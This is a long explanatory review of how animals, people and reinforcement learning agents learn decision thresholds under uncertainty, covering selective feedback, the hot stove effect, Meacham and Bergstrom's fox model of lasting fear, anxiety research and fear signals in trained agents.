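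De la Cuesta-Ferrer and colleagues conclude that the rats maximised their rewards, and report that they earned about 97% of the maximum. That percentage is weak evidence for this because the payoff curve is flat. With the stimulus spacing that the researchers used to plan the experiment, a rat that never moved its criterion from the midpoint would have earned 98% of the maximum in the rich and lean conditions. The positions of the criteria are better evidence. The best shift with that spacing is about 0.4, close to what the rats did, and their criteria moved towards each animal's own optimum as training went on. A complete account would also have to explain why pigeons in a similar task in 2013 shifted their criteria in the wrong direction.

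These animals also had little to fear. When they made an error, they missed a drink or a meal, and the pigeons also heard an unpleasant sound and had their light turned off briefly. Escaping a wolf is a much worse experience for a deer than missing a reward, and the deer may well learn from it. De la Cuesta-Ferrer and colleagues suggest adding mild shocks to test whether animals then learn more from their mistakes.

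### A criterion that never settles

Most of these rules keep moving the criterion after it reaches the right place. Norton and colleagues tested whether people do this too. They showed ten people tilted ellipses from two overlapping categories, with a d′ of 1, and revealed the true category after each one. In one block of 600 trials, people classified the ellipses. In another, they turned a line on the screen to mark their criterion before each ellipse appeared, so the researchers could see it directly.

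The categories stayed fixed throughout each block, so the best way to learn was to average every ellipse seen so far. People's choices fitted better with a model that has a short memory and gives the latest examples the most weight. The estimates imply that the newest ellipse in a category had a weight of roughly 25–30%, the one before it about 20%, and anything more than ten back almost none. The evidence for this model was stronger for the group than for individuals, since it was the sole best fit for only five of the ten people in each task. The lines that people set were off by about 7 degrees on average, but people were just as far off when they only had to copy a line, so much of that error may have come from imprecise hand movements.

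In a second experiment, also with ten people, both categories drifted together by a random amount, typically about 5 degrees, on every trial. People followed the drift with a delay of one to four trials and relied even more on recent examples. When they set the line themselves, an error-correcting rule fitted best. Like Kac's rule, it moves the line only after an error, but the step is larger when the ellipse is farther from the line.

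A short memory is useful in a changing world and only slightly reduces accuracy in a stable one. If the newest ellipse has a weight of 28%, the criterion varies by a little under 0.3 standard deviations, which lowers accuracy from 69% to about 68.5%. A person who kept averaging everything would avoid this loss but would be slow to notice if the categories began to move. The people in both experiments could correct themselves this quickly because they learned the right answer after every response, whereas an animal that runs from a sound often doesn't find out whether the threat was real.

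## Learning only from the risks one takes

A deer that keeps grazing after a rustle soon finds out whether there was a wolf, but a deer that runs usually doesn't. This is selective feedback, in which a learner discovers the truth about a case only if it acted in a certain way. The deer can recognise its misses and correct rejections, but it usually can't tell its hits from its false alarms.

A learning rule that works when the learner always finds out whether it was right can fail badly when feedback is selective. Kac's rule moves the criterion only after errors, so a deer that never recognised a false alarm would only ever lower its criterion. After enough narrow escapes it would run from every sound, and no later experience could raise the criterion again.

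### The hot stove effect

A learner that repeats what went well and drops what went badly corrects only some of its errors. It tries overrated options again and discovers its mistake, but it avoids underrated ones, so those errors last. This biases it against new options and against risky ones, which often turn out badly at first. *Adaptation as Information Restriction* (Denrell and March, 2001) calls this bias the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid once and afterwards avoided cold ones too.

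A learner can become biased against an option just by trying it less often after bad results. *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024) gives an example in which payoffs average zero and have a standard deviation of 1. The learner tries the option twice, then ten more times if the average so far is positive, but only once more if it is negative. A first average of +1 shrinks to about 0.17, because ten later payoffs dilute it, while a first average of −1 shrinks only to about −0.67. Over many learners, the final average is −0.14, and 59% of them end up below zero, even though each has averaged every payoff it saw. The bias fades as the number of trials grows.

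Learners who use Bayes' rule, and so allow for how little they have seen, do better. Denrell proves that their beliefs are right on average. But when payoffs and prior beliefs follow normal distributions, most of these learners still end up rating the option below their starting estimate, while a minority rate it well above.

Slower learning and more experimentation both weaken the effect. In the simulations in *Conformist social learning leads to self-organised prevention against adverse bias*, trial-and-error learners wrongly avoided a risky option mainly when they gave recent payoffs a lot of weight or nearly always chose what looked best. *Predator or provider?* models wild animals that meet both dangerous and harmless humans. Animals that gave the latest encounter a lot of weight were more likely to avoid humans, and once they avoided humans completely, they could not unlearn it. However,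 Denrell and March point out that a learner that is slow to give up also stays longer with options that really are bad.

### A fox at a burrow

Meacham and Bergstrom weigh these two mistakes against each other in a model of a fox that comes across burrows one at a time. Each burrow holds either a rabbit or a badger. If the fox digs, it gains 1 unit from a rabbit or loses 1 unit when a badger injures it. If it walks past, it gains nothing and learns nothing. Badgers occupy a quarter of the burrows in a good environment and three quarters in a bad one. The fox knows that the two environments are equally common, but not which one it lives in. Whatever it does, it has a 5% chance of dying between one burrow and the next.

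Digging earns an average of 0.5 units per burrow in the good environment and loses 0.5 in the bad one, so a fox that will see only one burrow has no reason to prefer digging to leaving. A fox with more burrows ahead has a reason to dig, because what it finds will help it decide about the rest. A badger is three times as probable in the bad environment, so finding one triples the odds that the environment is bad, while finding a rabbit divides those odds by three.

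Meacham and Bergstrom calculated the best rule by dynamic programming, which works backwards from the value of later decisions. With these numbers, the fox should dig until it has found two more badgers than rabbits. If it finds a badger, a rabbit and then two badgers, its estimated probability that the environment is bad goes from 50% to 75%, back to 50%, up to 75% and then to 90%. It then stops digging and gets no more evidence, so its estimate stays at 90% for life.

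After 20 burrows, 11.1% of the foxes in the good environment wrongly think it is probably bad, while only 0.2% of those in the bad environment wrongly think it is probably good.

A short calculation explains the first figure. Let x be the chance that, in the good environment, badgers ever get one ahead of rabbits. Either the first burrow holds a badger, or it holds a rabbit and badgers then have to gain two:

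x = 1/4 + (3/4)x²

The solution is 1/3. Getting two ahead means getting one ahead twice, so the probability that badgers ever do it is 1/9, or 11.1%. In the bad environment, badgers are certain to get two ahead eventually, so a fox that is too hopeful stays wrong only until then.

The asymmetry doesn't depend much on the numbers chosen. Meacham and Bergstrom varied the frequency of badgers in the two environments, and in over 93% of the combinations more foxes were wrong in the good environment. When they varied how much harm a badger does and how long a fox lives, this held for every combination. More foxes gave up wrongly when badgers did more harm or foxes' lives were shorter.

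### Why a more hopeful rule does worse

A fox that gives up in the good environment forgoes an average of 10 units over the rest of its life. The table compares four rules, using the same payoffs and death rate, to show whether foxes should persist for longer.

| The fox gives up when badgers lead by | Foxes in the good environment that give up | Lifetime payoff, good environment | Lifetime payoff, bad environment | Average |
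|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 7.0 | −0.9 | 3.03 |
| 2 | 11% | 9.1 | −1.7 | 3.67 |
| 3 | 4% | 9.7 | −2.5 | 3.61 |
| never | 0% | 10.0 | −10.0 | 0 |

Of the foxes for which badgers have just got two ahead, one in ten lives in the good environment and would gain an average of 7.0 units by persisting until badgers lead by three. The other nine would lose 0.91 each. Averaged over all ten, the gain is 0.70 and the loss is 0.82, so the extra persistence would rescue some unlucky foxes but lower the average return. Meacham and Bergstrom conclude that natural selection would replace any rule that made foxes persist longer with the optimal one.

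An optimal learning rule gives the best average result across everyone who might follow it, but not necessarily the best result for each learner. Some learners will be unlucky, so a minority can have far more false alarms than the smoke detector principle would justify, even though nothing is wrong with how they learn.

The trapped foxes' beliefs aren't biased either, in the sense that their confidence matches how often they are right. Each is 90% sure that its environment is bad, and exactly 90% of the foxes that give up are right. In the long run, 56% of foxes give up with this estimate, while the others become almost certain that the environment is good. The average estimated probability of a good environment is still 50%, as Denrell's result for Bayesian learners requires, although most foxes' estimates are lower.

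The optimal rule does best by a narrow margin, and only if the fox is right about how common good environments are. If more than about 54% of environments were good, giving up at a lead of three would be better. An animal whose surroundings are safer than its ancestors' were may therefore give up too soon. Meacham and Bergstrom mention the extreme case of foxes that still look out for badgers after badgers have died out.

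### Listening before digging

In a second version of the model, the fox can listen at the burrow first. Rabbits make an average noise of 0 in both environments. Badgers average 2 in the good environment and 1 in the bad one, and the standard deviation is always 0.5, so d′ is 4 in the good environment and 2 in the bad one. Badgers now occupy 20% of burrows in both. The fox still gains 1 unit from a rabbit, but it loses 19 from a badger.

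If the fox knew which environment it was in, the classic rule would give its threshold for leaving. Leaving saves 19 units if there is a badger and loses 1 if there is a rabbit, so

β = (0.8/0.2) × (1/19) = 0.21

and ln β is −1.56. In the bad environment, the threshold is 1.56/2, or 0.78 standard deviations, below the midpoint of 0.5. Each standard deviation is 0.5 on the noise scale, so the threshold is at 0.11. In the good environment, it is 1.56/4, or 0.39 standard deviations, below the midpoint of 1, which puts it at 0.81.

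Meacham and Bergstrom used dynamic programming to find the best rule for a fox that doesn't know which environment it is in. The fox should always dig when the noise is below 0.11 and never when it is above 0.81, which are the two classic thresholds. Between them, the decision depends on how likely the fox thinks it is to be in the bad environment. As the fox learns, its criterion moves from one threshold towards the other.

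A fox that settles on the wrong threshold for its environment does much worse. In the good environment, a fox with a threshold of 0.81 digs up 95% of the rabbits and earns 0.73 units per burrow. With a threshold of 0.11, it digs up only 59% and earns 0.47. In the bad environment, it earns 0.33 units per burrow with the lower threshold and loses 0.57 with the higher one.

After 20 burrows, 8.8% of foxes in the good environment think it is probably bad, and 4.5% in the bad environment think it is probably good. The gap is narrower than before because the fox now hears something at every burrow, including those it leaves, so it can't get stuck with a wrong belief forever.

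Some asymmetry remains because a noise alone is weaker evidence than a noise followed by digging. Suppose a burrow makes a noise of 0.7, which is about 1.5 times as probable in the bad environment. A fox that thinks its environment is good will dig. If it is right, it has a 98% chance of finding a rabbit, and finding one cancels the evidence from the noise because rabbits sound the same in both environments. If it is wrong, it has a 36% chance of meeting a badger, which multiplies the odds of a bad environment by about 25, and one such meeting is usually enough to correct its belief. A fox that already suspects its environment is bad walks past and remains more suspicious than it was before the noise.

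A fox can become too ready to leave either by meeting a badger after a modest noise or by hearing a series of ambiguous noises without ever meeting one. Very loud burrows are reassuring, since a noise of 2 is about seven times as probable in the good environment as in the bad one. Meacham and Bergstrom speculate, without testing the idea, that the first case resembles post-traumatic stress disorder and the second resembles anxiety in people who believe that disaster comes without warning.

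### What the fox never faces

The fox's environment stays the same for life. If it could change, old evidence would lose its value, and a fox that had given up on burrows should try one now and then. *Patterns of choice adaptation in dynamic risky environments* reports an experiment in which some people learned only about the options they chose. In the second period of the task, they made the better choice 44% of the time when an option was improving and 67% when one was deteriorating. With feedback on every option, the figures were 52% and 64%. Selective feedback seems to account for about half of the gap, and people are slow to notice improvements for other reasons too.

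Badgers injure the fox but never kill it, whereas a deer that is too reluctant to run from wolves may die before it can correct its mistake. Deer have to learn from harmless rustles, narrow escapes and the fate of other deer, and each experiment puts the deer's life at risk. Deer should therefore stop experimenting sooner than the fox, so more of them would remain needlessly afraid.

The fox's fear does not make badgers more common, and further experience would correct it. Meacham and Bergstrom contrast this with a student who fails some tests, becomes nervous about the next one and fails it because of nerves. The student doesn't avoid tests, but each new result confirms the fear and makes the problem worse.

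### People in learning traps

In *The limits of learning*, Rich and Gureckis (2018) call a false belief that persists despite long experience a "learning trap". People in their experiments reliably fell into one, even after changes to the task that should have helped. Traps are less common when people also see the outcomes of the options they avoided.

Liquin and Gopnik (2022), in *Children are more exploratory and learn more than adults*, gave 42 adults a simple version of this problem. Sixteen toy blocks were black or white and spotted or striped. Blocks with three of the four combinations earned a star when placed on a machine, and blocks with the fourth lost two. Putting a block away lost no stars but didn't reveal whether the block was safe. Suppose someone finds that a black spotted block is safe and a white striped one loses stars. The rule "white blocks are bad" fits both results,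 but a person who follows it will put away the white spotted blocks, which are safe, and never discover the mistake.

The adults tried only 59% of the safe blocks. 10% of them worked out the true rule, while 69% settled on a rule about colour alone or pattern alone. They finished with an average of 9.6 stars, compared with the 16 that someone who followed the true rule throughout would have had.

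Children aged four to seven tried 84% of the safe blocks, and 70% of the children gave the true rule. The 70% is inflated because Liquin and Gopnik excluded 31 children whose answers contradicted what they had seen, so a child who had tried all four combinations was counted only if they gave the true rule. A further experiment that treated all ages alike still found that children explored and learned more than adults. Like adults, the children expected a loss from blocks they were unsure about, but they tried them anyway.

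In a final experiment, children who received the kind of evidence that adults collect reached the same conclusions as adults, and adults who received children's evidence learned like children. This strongly supports the hot stove explanation, because it indicates that the adults' error came from missing feedback and not from how they reason. Despite their curiosity, the children finished with 9.4 stickers, about as many as the adults had stars, because they lost stickers on bad blocks and had only 16 blocks in which to use what they learned.

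Avoiding losses may sustain false beliefs better than seeking gains. In *The road not taken*, Vanlooy, Harris and colleagues (2026) ran two experiments with about 300 people each. Participants watched 16 draws from two identical bags of coloured balls, 12 from one bag and 4 from the other, which led many to think the bags differed. They then drew 84 times from whichever bag they liked. Participants won points for drawing certain balls in one experiment and lost points for drawing certain balls in the other.

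When a quarter of draws brought a loss, people still thought at the end that the bags differed by an average of 7 percentage points. When three quarters of draws won points, the remaining difference was 4 points, which could have been chance. Vanlooy and colleagues conclude that it matters whether people are avoiding losses or seeking gains, but the gap between 7 and 4 could easily be chance too. A comparison within the loss experiment is more convincing. The false belief almost disappeared when three quarters of draws brought a loss but lasted when losses were rare, because people who seldom lose with one bag have little reason to try the other.

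### Exposure therapy

Patients in exposure therapy repeatedly face what they fear instead of avoiding it. Meacham and Bergstrom's model predicts that this should work, because it gives patients the feedback they missed through avoidance.

Suppose a fox has given up in the good environment without cues, and someone makes it dig once more. It has a 75% chance of finding a rabbit. Finding one lowers its estimated probability that the environment is bad from 90% to 75%, so under its own rule it keeps digging. From there, the chance that it will never again have found two more badgers than rabbits is two in three. One forced dig therefore gets half of the foxes that had given up to keep digging for good.

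In the bad environment, a fox loses about 0.7 units on average from the same push. Nine in ten foxes that have given up live there, so pushing all of them would do slightly more harm than good. A therapist can do better because they know that lifts and supermarkets are safe. Exposure works by giving patients this knowledge, so it can help even those who followed a good learning rule.

Avoidance explains why a fear lasts better than it explains how the fear began. *Computation in Psychotherapy, or How Computational Psychiatry Can Aid Learning-Based Psychological Therapies* argues that avoidance can greatly slow the correction of a fearful belief but can't strengthen it. When the fox has no cues, its estimate stays at exactly 90% however many burrows it walks past. A fear that grows while the person stays at home must have another cause, such as the ambiguous noises in the second version of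 the model.

Fear can also spread to harmless things that resemble a real danger. In *Anxiety sensitivity and intolerance of uncertainty track distinct neurobehavioral dimensions of avoidance*, Berg, Emich and colleagues (2026) studied this in 58 people with anxiety-related disorders and 77 without. Participants guided a farmer to a garden by a short road or a long one. The short road gave better harvests but led to an electric shock when a ring of a certain size was on the screen. Rings of other sizes were safe.

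The patients' avoidance fell less steeply than other participants' as the rings became less like the dangerous one, but they also avoided the dangerous ring less often. A lower criterion would have made them avoid it more, so the pattern looks more like poorer discrimination between danger and safety. Two traits linked to anxiety disorders, fear of anxious feelings and intolerance of uncertainty, didn't predict how far avoidance spread. The task also couldn't produce a learning trap, because the farmer took the short road automatically on half of the main-phase trials, so everyone kept seeing that the other rings were safe.

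### Do anxious people learn differently?

Many researchers have looked for a link between anxiety and the learning rate, the fraction by which a person moves an estimate towards each new outcome. Bruckner, Heekeren and Nassar (2025) review conflicting findings in *Understanding learning through uncertainty and bias*. In one study, people with untreated mood and anxiety disorders had especially high learning rates after negative feedback, but in another, making volunteers anxious lowered their learning rates. Some studies found that anxious people adjust their learning rates too little when an environment becomes more changeable, while several recent studies found no relationship. Bruckner and colleagues point to differences in tasks and models, and add that the reliability of the measures is often unknown.

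McCoy and Lawson (2025), in *The relationship between anxious traits and learning about changes in stochasticity*, tried to separate two kinds of uncertainty that earlier tasks had mixed. Participants repeatedly chose between two cups, one of which hid a coin more often. The researchers independently varied how often the better cup changed and how reliable it was. Among the first 80 participants, when the cups became less reliable, switching after a loss increased more in those with more anxious traits. In a replication with 160 people, anxiety was instead related to how often people repeated a choice that had just won, and the relationship depended on both kinds of uncertainty. Because the effect changed form between two nearly identical experiments, it is weak evidence for any particular account of anxious learning.

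Meacham and Bergstrom's explanation doesn't depend on such a difference, because all their foxes learn by the same rule and only their luck varies. The cup task can't test their explanation, since participants had to choose a cup every time and always saw the result. A better test would give people with and without anxiety disorders a task like Liquin and Gopnik's, where anyone who declines a block learns nothing about it, and then have everyone try every kind of block. If missing feedback keeps the anxious group away from safe blocks, its choices should then become like the other group's. If the group still avoids them, its members probably learn differently or mind the losses more.

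## What reinforcement learning agents learn about thresholds

Researchers can calculate an artificial agent's optimal threshold because the designer sets the payoffs, the base rate and the noise in the evidence. They can rarely do this for an animal, because they don't know what each outcome is worth to it. Algebra shows that an agent that learns the value of each action should reach the optimal threshold in a simple task. Trained agents often learn a different threshold, either because they learned badly or because their training rewarded something other than the original payoffs.

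### Where two values cross

A deer that learns separate estimates for running and grazing is using a simple case of Q-learning, a standard form of reinforcement learning. If Q(x, a) is its estimate for action a when the evidence is x, and the task ends after one action, the update is

Q(x, a) ← Q(x, a) + η[r − Q(x, a)]

Here r is the reward and η is the learning rate. The estimate Q stops drifting once it equals the average reward for that action at that level of evidence, because r − Q then averages zero. The optimal rule compares these averages for running and grazing, which are equal when the posterior probability of a wolf is L/(L + G). A deer that always takes the action with the higher estimate therefore switches from grazing to running exactly at the optimal threshold, without estimating that probability. With Nesse's costs, the estimate for running is −100 at every level of evidence.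 The estimate for grazing falls from almost 0 for faint sounds to almost −10,000 for loud ones, and it passes −100 where the probability of a wolf is 1%.

The deer doesn't need to find out which of its runs were false alarms, because the penalty for running is 100 either way. But it has to keep trying both actions at every level of evidence, since it gets no feedback about an action it has stopped taking. Its learning rate also has to shrink over time, or its estimates will keep fluctuating with the latest rewards.

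When a task has several steps, the immediate reward is only part of what an action is worth. The agent then replaces r in the update with

r + γ × max Q(x′, a′)

where x′ is what it observes next, the maximum is its highest estimate for any action there, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards. The value of running now includes what the deer can expect from its later choices, so the agent can in principle learn the thresholds for repeated danger that a fixed table of payoffs gets wrong.

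### Learning when to stop looking

*Sequential sampling without comparison to boundary through model-free reinforcement learning* (Esmaily, Moran and colleagues, 2024) applies reinforcement learning to a task that psychologists usually explain with the drift-diffusion model. An agent watches noisy dots drift left or right, and at each moment it can answer "left", answer "right" or wait. A correct answer earns 20, a wrong one loses 50 and each wait loses 1. The agent keeps a running total of the evidence and learns the value of each action at each total, but it has no preset boundary at which to stop. After training, waiting has the highest value when the total is near zero, and answering becomes more valuable than waiting at a total of about 20 on either side.

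The agent starts by answering almost at once, because all its estimates begin at zero and two of its three actions are answers. It slows down as it learns that hasty answers lose points. Animals in several experiments instead became faster with training, though changing the agent's starting estimates can remove this difference.

Esmaily and colleagues held the strength of the motion constant and calculated the stopping point with the highest expected reward, to see how close the agent came to it. In their main example, a correct answer earns 500 points, a wrong one loses 1,200 and each wait loses 1. By their formula, the best stopping point is a total of about 11. An agent that stopped there would be right only 63% of the time and would lose about 235 points per trial, compared with 350 if it guessed immediately and about 317 if it waited for a total of 20.

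The agent stopped close to the best point when its learning rate was small, but with a large one it overshot and spent more time waiting without becoming much more accurate. The hot stove effect may be the reason. After one heavily penalized mistake, a fast learner sharply lowers the value of answering at that total, so it waits there and doesn't learn that answering was usually worthwhile.

Esmaily and colleagues picked this example from a range of payoffs where the agent did well, and the gap was larger outside that range. When the motion was strong, the agent stopped too early. The experiment is good evidence that an agent can learn a sensible stopping point by itself, but weaker evidence that it will learn the best one.

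Aushev, Clarte and colleagues (2023), in *Online Simulator-Based Experimental Design for Cognitive Model Selection*, trained an agent on a task closer to the deer's. It could report that a signal was present or absent, or look again for a penalty of 0.05. It gained 2 for a correct rejection and between 1 and 7 for a hit, and lost 1 for an error. An agent with no looks left should report a signal when the posterior probability is above 60% if a hit earns 1, and above 27% if it earns 7. Aushev and colleagues were testing a way to tell psychological models apart, so they didn't compare the agent's criterion with these figures. That comparison would directly test whether the agent had learned the optimal rule.

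### Learning to notice a change

Cooper and Meyn (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning Design for Quickest Change Detection*, trained agents to detect a change that happens at an unknown time. The agent receives the running total of evidence from Page's rule and learns the value of raising the alarm and of waiting at each total. The penalty is 1 for each step the alarm comes after the change and κ for each step it comes before. A single observation is weak evidence, with a d′ of 0.5.

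In almost every successful run, the two values crossed once, so the agent had learned a single threshold. When κ was 27 or more, its average cost was within 5% of the cost of the best threshold for the same running total.

Cooper and Meyn also gave some agents a running total based on wrong assumptions about the shape of the noise. These agents again came within 5% of the best threshold for that total, but even the best threshold performed poorly. They had learned a good criterion, but learning couldn't restore the sensitivity lost by using the faulty total.

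Cooper and Meyn gave the agents a lot of help. They used theory to choose the range of thresholds from which the agents gathered experience, and they chose the mathematical form of the value estimates after preliminary experiments. The simplest version of the algorithm was stable only if it hardly ever explored, so they relied on a more complex one.

They also considered a method that skips the values and adjusts the threshold directly, by estimating how the cost changes as the threshold moves. The estimated slope reached zero very close to the best threshold, but single estimates varied so widely that an agent would need very long runs to use them, much as the deer would need many trials to compare two nearby criteria.

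### Disasters that hardly ever happen

Rare disasters are difficult to learn from even when the agent keeps a separate estimate for every situation. Suppose a rustle has a 2% chance of being a wolf. A deer loses 200 calories on average if it keeps grazing and 100 if it runs, so it should run. But 98 times out of 100, it loses nothing by grazing.

If the deer has a learning rate of 0.1 and keeps grazing at this level of evidence, each miss lowers its estimate by about 1,000. Every safe rustle then moves the estimate a tenth of the way back to zero. After a little over 20 safe rustles, the estimate is above −100 again, and grazing looks better than running. The estimate would favour the wrong action about 60% of the time. With a learning rate of 0.01, that would fall to about 16%, but the deer would need far more experience to learn anything.

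An agent that stores its estimates in a neural network can forget a disaster altogether. The network uses the same connections for all situations, so training on recent, safe experience can overwrite what the agent learned about danger. A table has a separate entry for each situation, and that entry stays the same until the agent encounters the situation again.

*Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2018) tested an early deep-learning agent on a game called Adventure Seeker. The player walks left or right on a hill and earns more the higher it stands, but falls off if it goes too far. The best policy is to walk uphill below a certain threshold and downhill above it. The agent quickly learned to avoid the edge, but with further training it came to walk uphill everywhere, so it kept falling off from time to time. A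 larger penalty for falling doesn't solve the problem, because the network forgets the penalty once its stored experience no longer includes falls.

Lipton and colleagues added a second network that estimates how likely the agent is to meet a disaster within a few moves. The agent permanently stores the states that came just before disasters, and it subtracts a multiple of the estimate from the value of entering a state. In Adventure Seeker, agents with this fear signal took at most 14 runs to stop falling. Without the signal, replaying the disasters more often didn't help. In the video game Seaquest, the signal raised the agent's score, but the agent died about as often as before.

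### Fear signals change what is optimal

An agent with a fear signal maximises its reward minus the fear penalty, so it can learn perfectly and still have the wrong threshold for the original payoffs. Suppose that whenever the deer grazes, it subtracts a penalty of 10,000 times the probability of a wolf, on top of the real loss. It will run when that probability exceeds 0.5% instead of 1%. With a base rate of 1% and a d′ of 2, it misses 9% of wolves instead of 16%, but runs from 26% of harmless rustles instead of 16%. Its real losses rise from 32 to 35 calories per rustle. Further training won't correct this, because the deer has already found the best threshold for reward minus penalty.

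The network in Lipton and colleagues' method also overestimates danger, because half of its training examples come from the store of dangerous states and half from safe ones, whatever the true proportions. If only 1% of the states an agent meets are dangerous, the network's estimate of the odds of danger will be about 99 times too high, so a 1% chance will come out as 50%.

Lipton and colleagues prove a limit on how much reward the agent can lose because of an accurate fear signal. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the average loss is at most the penalty multiplied by the share of time the best policy spends in danger. In the Atari games they set the penalty at 0.5, so if the best policy was in danger 1% of the time, the limit would be 0.005. In Adventure Seeker they set it at 40, so the same 1% would make the limit 0.4. The guarantee is weak there, especially because the reward is highest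 just short of the edge.

In *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning*, Sanchez, Sahin and colleagues (2025) gave the fear signal its own threshold. Their agent has to walk to a goal in a simulated street, where some moves end the episode without a penalty. A memory network compares the agent's last few views with 38 short examples of heading into danger. If the resemblance exceeds the threshold, the agent receives a penalty. Sanchez and colleagues expected a low threshold to make the agent avoid too much, which they compare to generalised anxiety disorder.

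| Fear signal | Average episode length (maximum 150 steps) | Average reward from reaching the goal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 115 | 0 |
| Single views, no sequence | 61 | 0.000 |
| Sequence, low level (0.25) | 129 | 0.001 |
| Sequence, middle level (0.60) | 135 | 0.000 |
| Sequence, high level (0.95) | 108 | 0.001 |

The agents with low and middle levels survived longer on average, but they almost never reached the goal, so the experiment can't show which level best balances safety against reward. Episodes were longest with the middle level, but the averages come from only five runs. The clearest result is that a badly designed fear signal can make an agent less safe. When the signal compared single views, it constantly gave the agent a small penalty. The best way to stop the penalties was to end the episode quickly, and episodes were about half as long as without a fear signal.

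### When the penalty goes but the avoidance stays

A shifted threshold can come from bad learning or from a different objective, and changing the payoffs helps distinguish the two. Prasad (2027), in *A Transdiagnostic Space of Disorder-Like Phenotypes in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, did this with agents that could choose between two goals. One goal lay at the end of a corridor lined with lava. The other had a safe approach of the same length but was worth only 15% as much.

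Ordinary agents chose the risky goal 73% of the time. Prasad then added a penalty for having threats in view and increased it in four steps, and the share fell to 43%, 20%, 10% and 0%. The agents still reached one of the goals, so they had become less willing to take the risky route, as their new payoffs required, without becoming worse at the task. A scrambled penalty of the same size and frequency, unrelated to the actual threats, produced little or no avoidance.

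When Prasad removed the penalty, the agents kept avoiding the corridor. Avoidance had suited the payoffs during training but was now a mistake. Gradually exposing the agents to the corridor corrected it. Missing feedback would explain both findings, since an agent can't discover that the penalty has gone unless it enters the corridor.

### Pessimistic values

*Natural and engineered safe reinforcement learning* (Mahajan and Seymour, 2026) reviews several ways to make an agent give more weight to bad outcomes. One is to judge an action by the average of its worst outcomes instead of all of them. If the deer considers only the worst tenth of outcomes, a 0.1% chance of a wolf counts as a 1% chance, so it runs when the probability exceeds 0.1%. That is the best threshold for a deer whose misses are ten times as harmful. According to Mahajan and Seymour, Shen and Dayan used an objective of this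 kind to describe why some mice boldly explore an unfamiliar object and others are timid. They also let the mice's initial beliefs about hazards differ.

An agent can also be pessimistic about its own later choices. Ordinary Q-learning assumes that the agent will take the best action at the next step. In pessimistic Q-learning, the value of the next state is a mixture of the best and the worst action available there:

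(1 − w) × (value of the best action) + w × (value of the worst action)

The weight w runs from 0 to 1. Suppose a deer is on a path that leads to a wolf. At each point it can turn back, which is worth 0, or take another step. Only the last step, which brings it to the wolf, does harm, which is 100 units. The table gives the learned value of stepping forward when γ is 1.

| Steps from the wolf | w = 0 | w = 0.5 | w = 0.9 |
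|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 | −100 | −100 |
| 2 | 0 | −50 | −90 |
| 3 | 0 | −25 | −81 |
| 4 | 0 | −12.5 | −73 |
| 5 | 0 | −6.3 | −66 |

With w at 0, the deer avoids only the last step, because it expects to turn back in time. With w at 0.5, it would refuse a single offer of 10 units of food to step forward from four steps away, and with w at 0.9, it would refuse the same offer from 22 steps away. Both pessimistic deer know exactly where the wolf is, but they avoid safe places because they don't trust themselves to stop before reaching it.

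Zorowitz, Momennejad and Daw (2020) used this rule to explain anxiety. Mahajan and Seymour report that a single belief, that future avoidance will fail, can produce exaggerated estimates of threat, fear that spreads to safe situations and avoidance that persists. The explanation is simple, but other mechanisms can also make fear spread or persist, including the missing feedback that affected Meacham and Bergstrom's foxes. The pessimism can also be justified. If the deer really did take the worst action half the time, the values in the middle column would be correct, and it would be right to stay further away. To test the explanation in patients, researchers would have to measure both how dangerous patients think the situation is and how much control they expect to have later.

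### A built-in push to withdraw

Designers can also keep the objective unchanged and push the agent towards safer actions while it learns. Mahajan and Seymour describe a model with two learning systems. One learns the value of each action from all rewards and punishments. The other learns only how much pain to expect, and later rewards can't erase what it has learned. It adds a push towards withdrawal where it expects more pain. Mahajan and Seymour call this second system Pavlovian, after the physiologist Ivan Pavlov, because it resembles animals' reflexes to signals of pain.

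A constant bonus of 50 units for running would lower the deer's posterior threshold from 1% to 0.5%. A fear penalty that doubled the harm of a miss would have the same effect, so an observer who knew only the threshold couldn't tell which one was used. But a designer can reduce the bonus as the deer gains experience, so that the threshold returns to 1%.

In simulations of the model, agents crossed a grid to reach a goal worth 1, and some squares on the way caused pain worth −0.1. The push could vary in strength from 0 to 1. A constant push of 0.5 reduced the total pain over 1,000 attempts, but the agents needed more steps to learn the route. With a constant push of 0.9, they did badly on both measures because they lost track of the goal and ran into more pain while searching for it.

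A push that depended on uncertainty worked better. The agent kept a running average of its prediction errors, and the push was stronger when that average was higher. These agents suffered almost as little pain as those with a constant push of 0.5, and learned in fewer steps. The push didn't fade completely, because one move in ten went in an unintended direction and the agent could never predict those slips. The settings that linked the push to the errors needed separate tuning for each simulated environment, so the results show that a good flexible push exists, but an agent would still have to find it.

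A test with 28 people gave mixed support to the idea that the urge to withdraw follows uncertainty. In virtual reality, each person met jellyfish of four colours and had to touch them or pull back to avoid an electric shock. For two of the colours, the choice made no difference to the chance of a shock until the second half of the session. A model based on this idea fitted people's choices and reaction times better than one with a constant urge, but simpler measures of the same behaviour showed no significant effect. Uncertainty only fell during the session, so an urge that faded with practice might explain the results equally well. Testing a second group that started with predictable jellyfish and moved on to unpredictable ones would separate these explanations.

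### Mice and agents facing the same robot

*Of Mice and Machines* (Han, Espinosa and colleagues, 2025) compared eight mice with trained agents on a task that required avoiding a predator. To reach water, the thirsty mice crossed an arena with obstacles while a robot chased them and blew air at them if it got close. The agents learned in a simulated copy of the arena, where they earned 1 point for reaching the goal and lost 1 if the robot caught them.

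The mice reached the goal without being caught 86% of the time and the agents about 80%, but they behaved very differently. About 70% of the mice's paths followed the walls, and none of the agents' did. The mice visited 77% of the arena, compared with 21% for the agents, and often paused near the entrance when they couldn't see the robot, while the agents headed straight for the goal. The mice also started to avoid the robot after a single puff of air, whereas the agents usually needed several.

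Han and colleagues conclude that the agents lack an instinct for self-preservation, but the payoffs explain much of the difference. If an agent could stay out of the arena for a payoff of 0, it should enter whenever its chance of being caught was below 50%. With a 20% chance of being caught, it would earn 0.6 on average. A long wait for a safer route may not be worthwhile either if later rewards count for less. If each step of delay reduced the value of the outcome by 1%, an agent should wait no more than 18 steps to raise its success rate from 80% to 86%.

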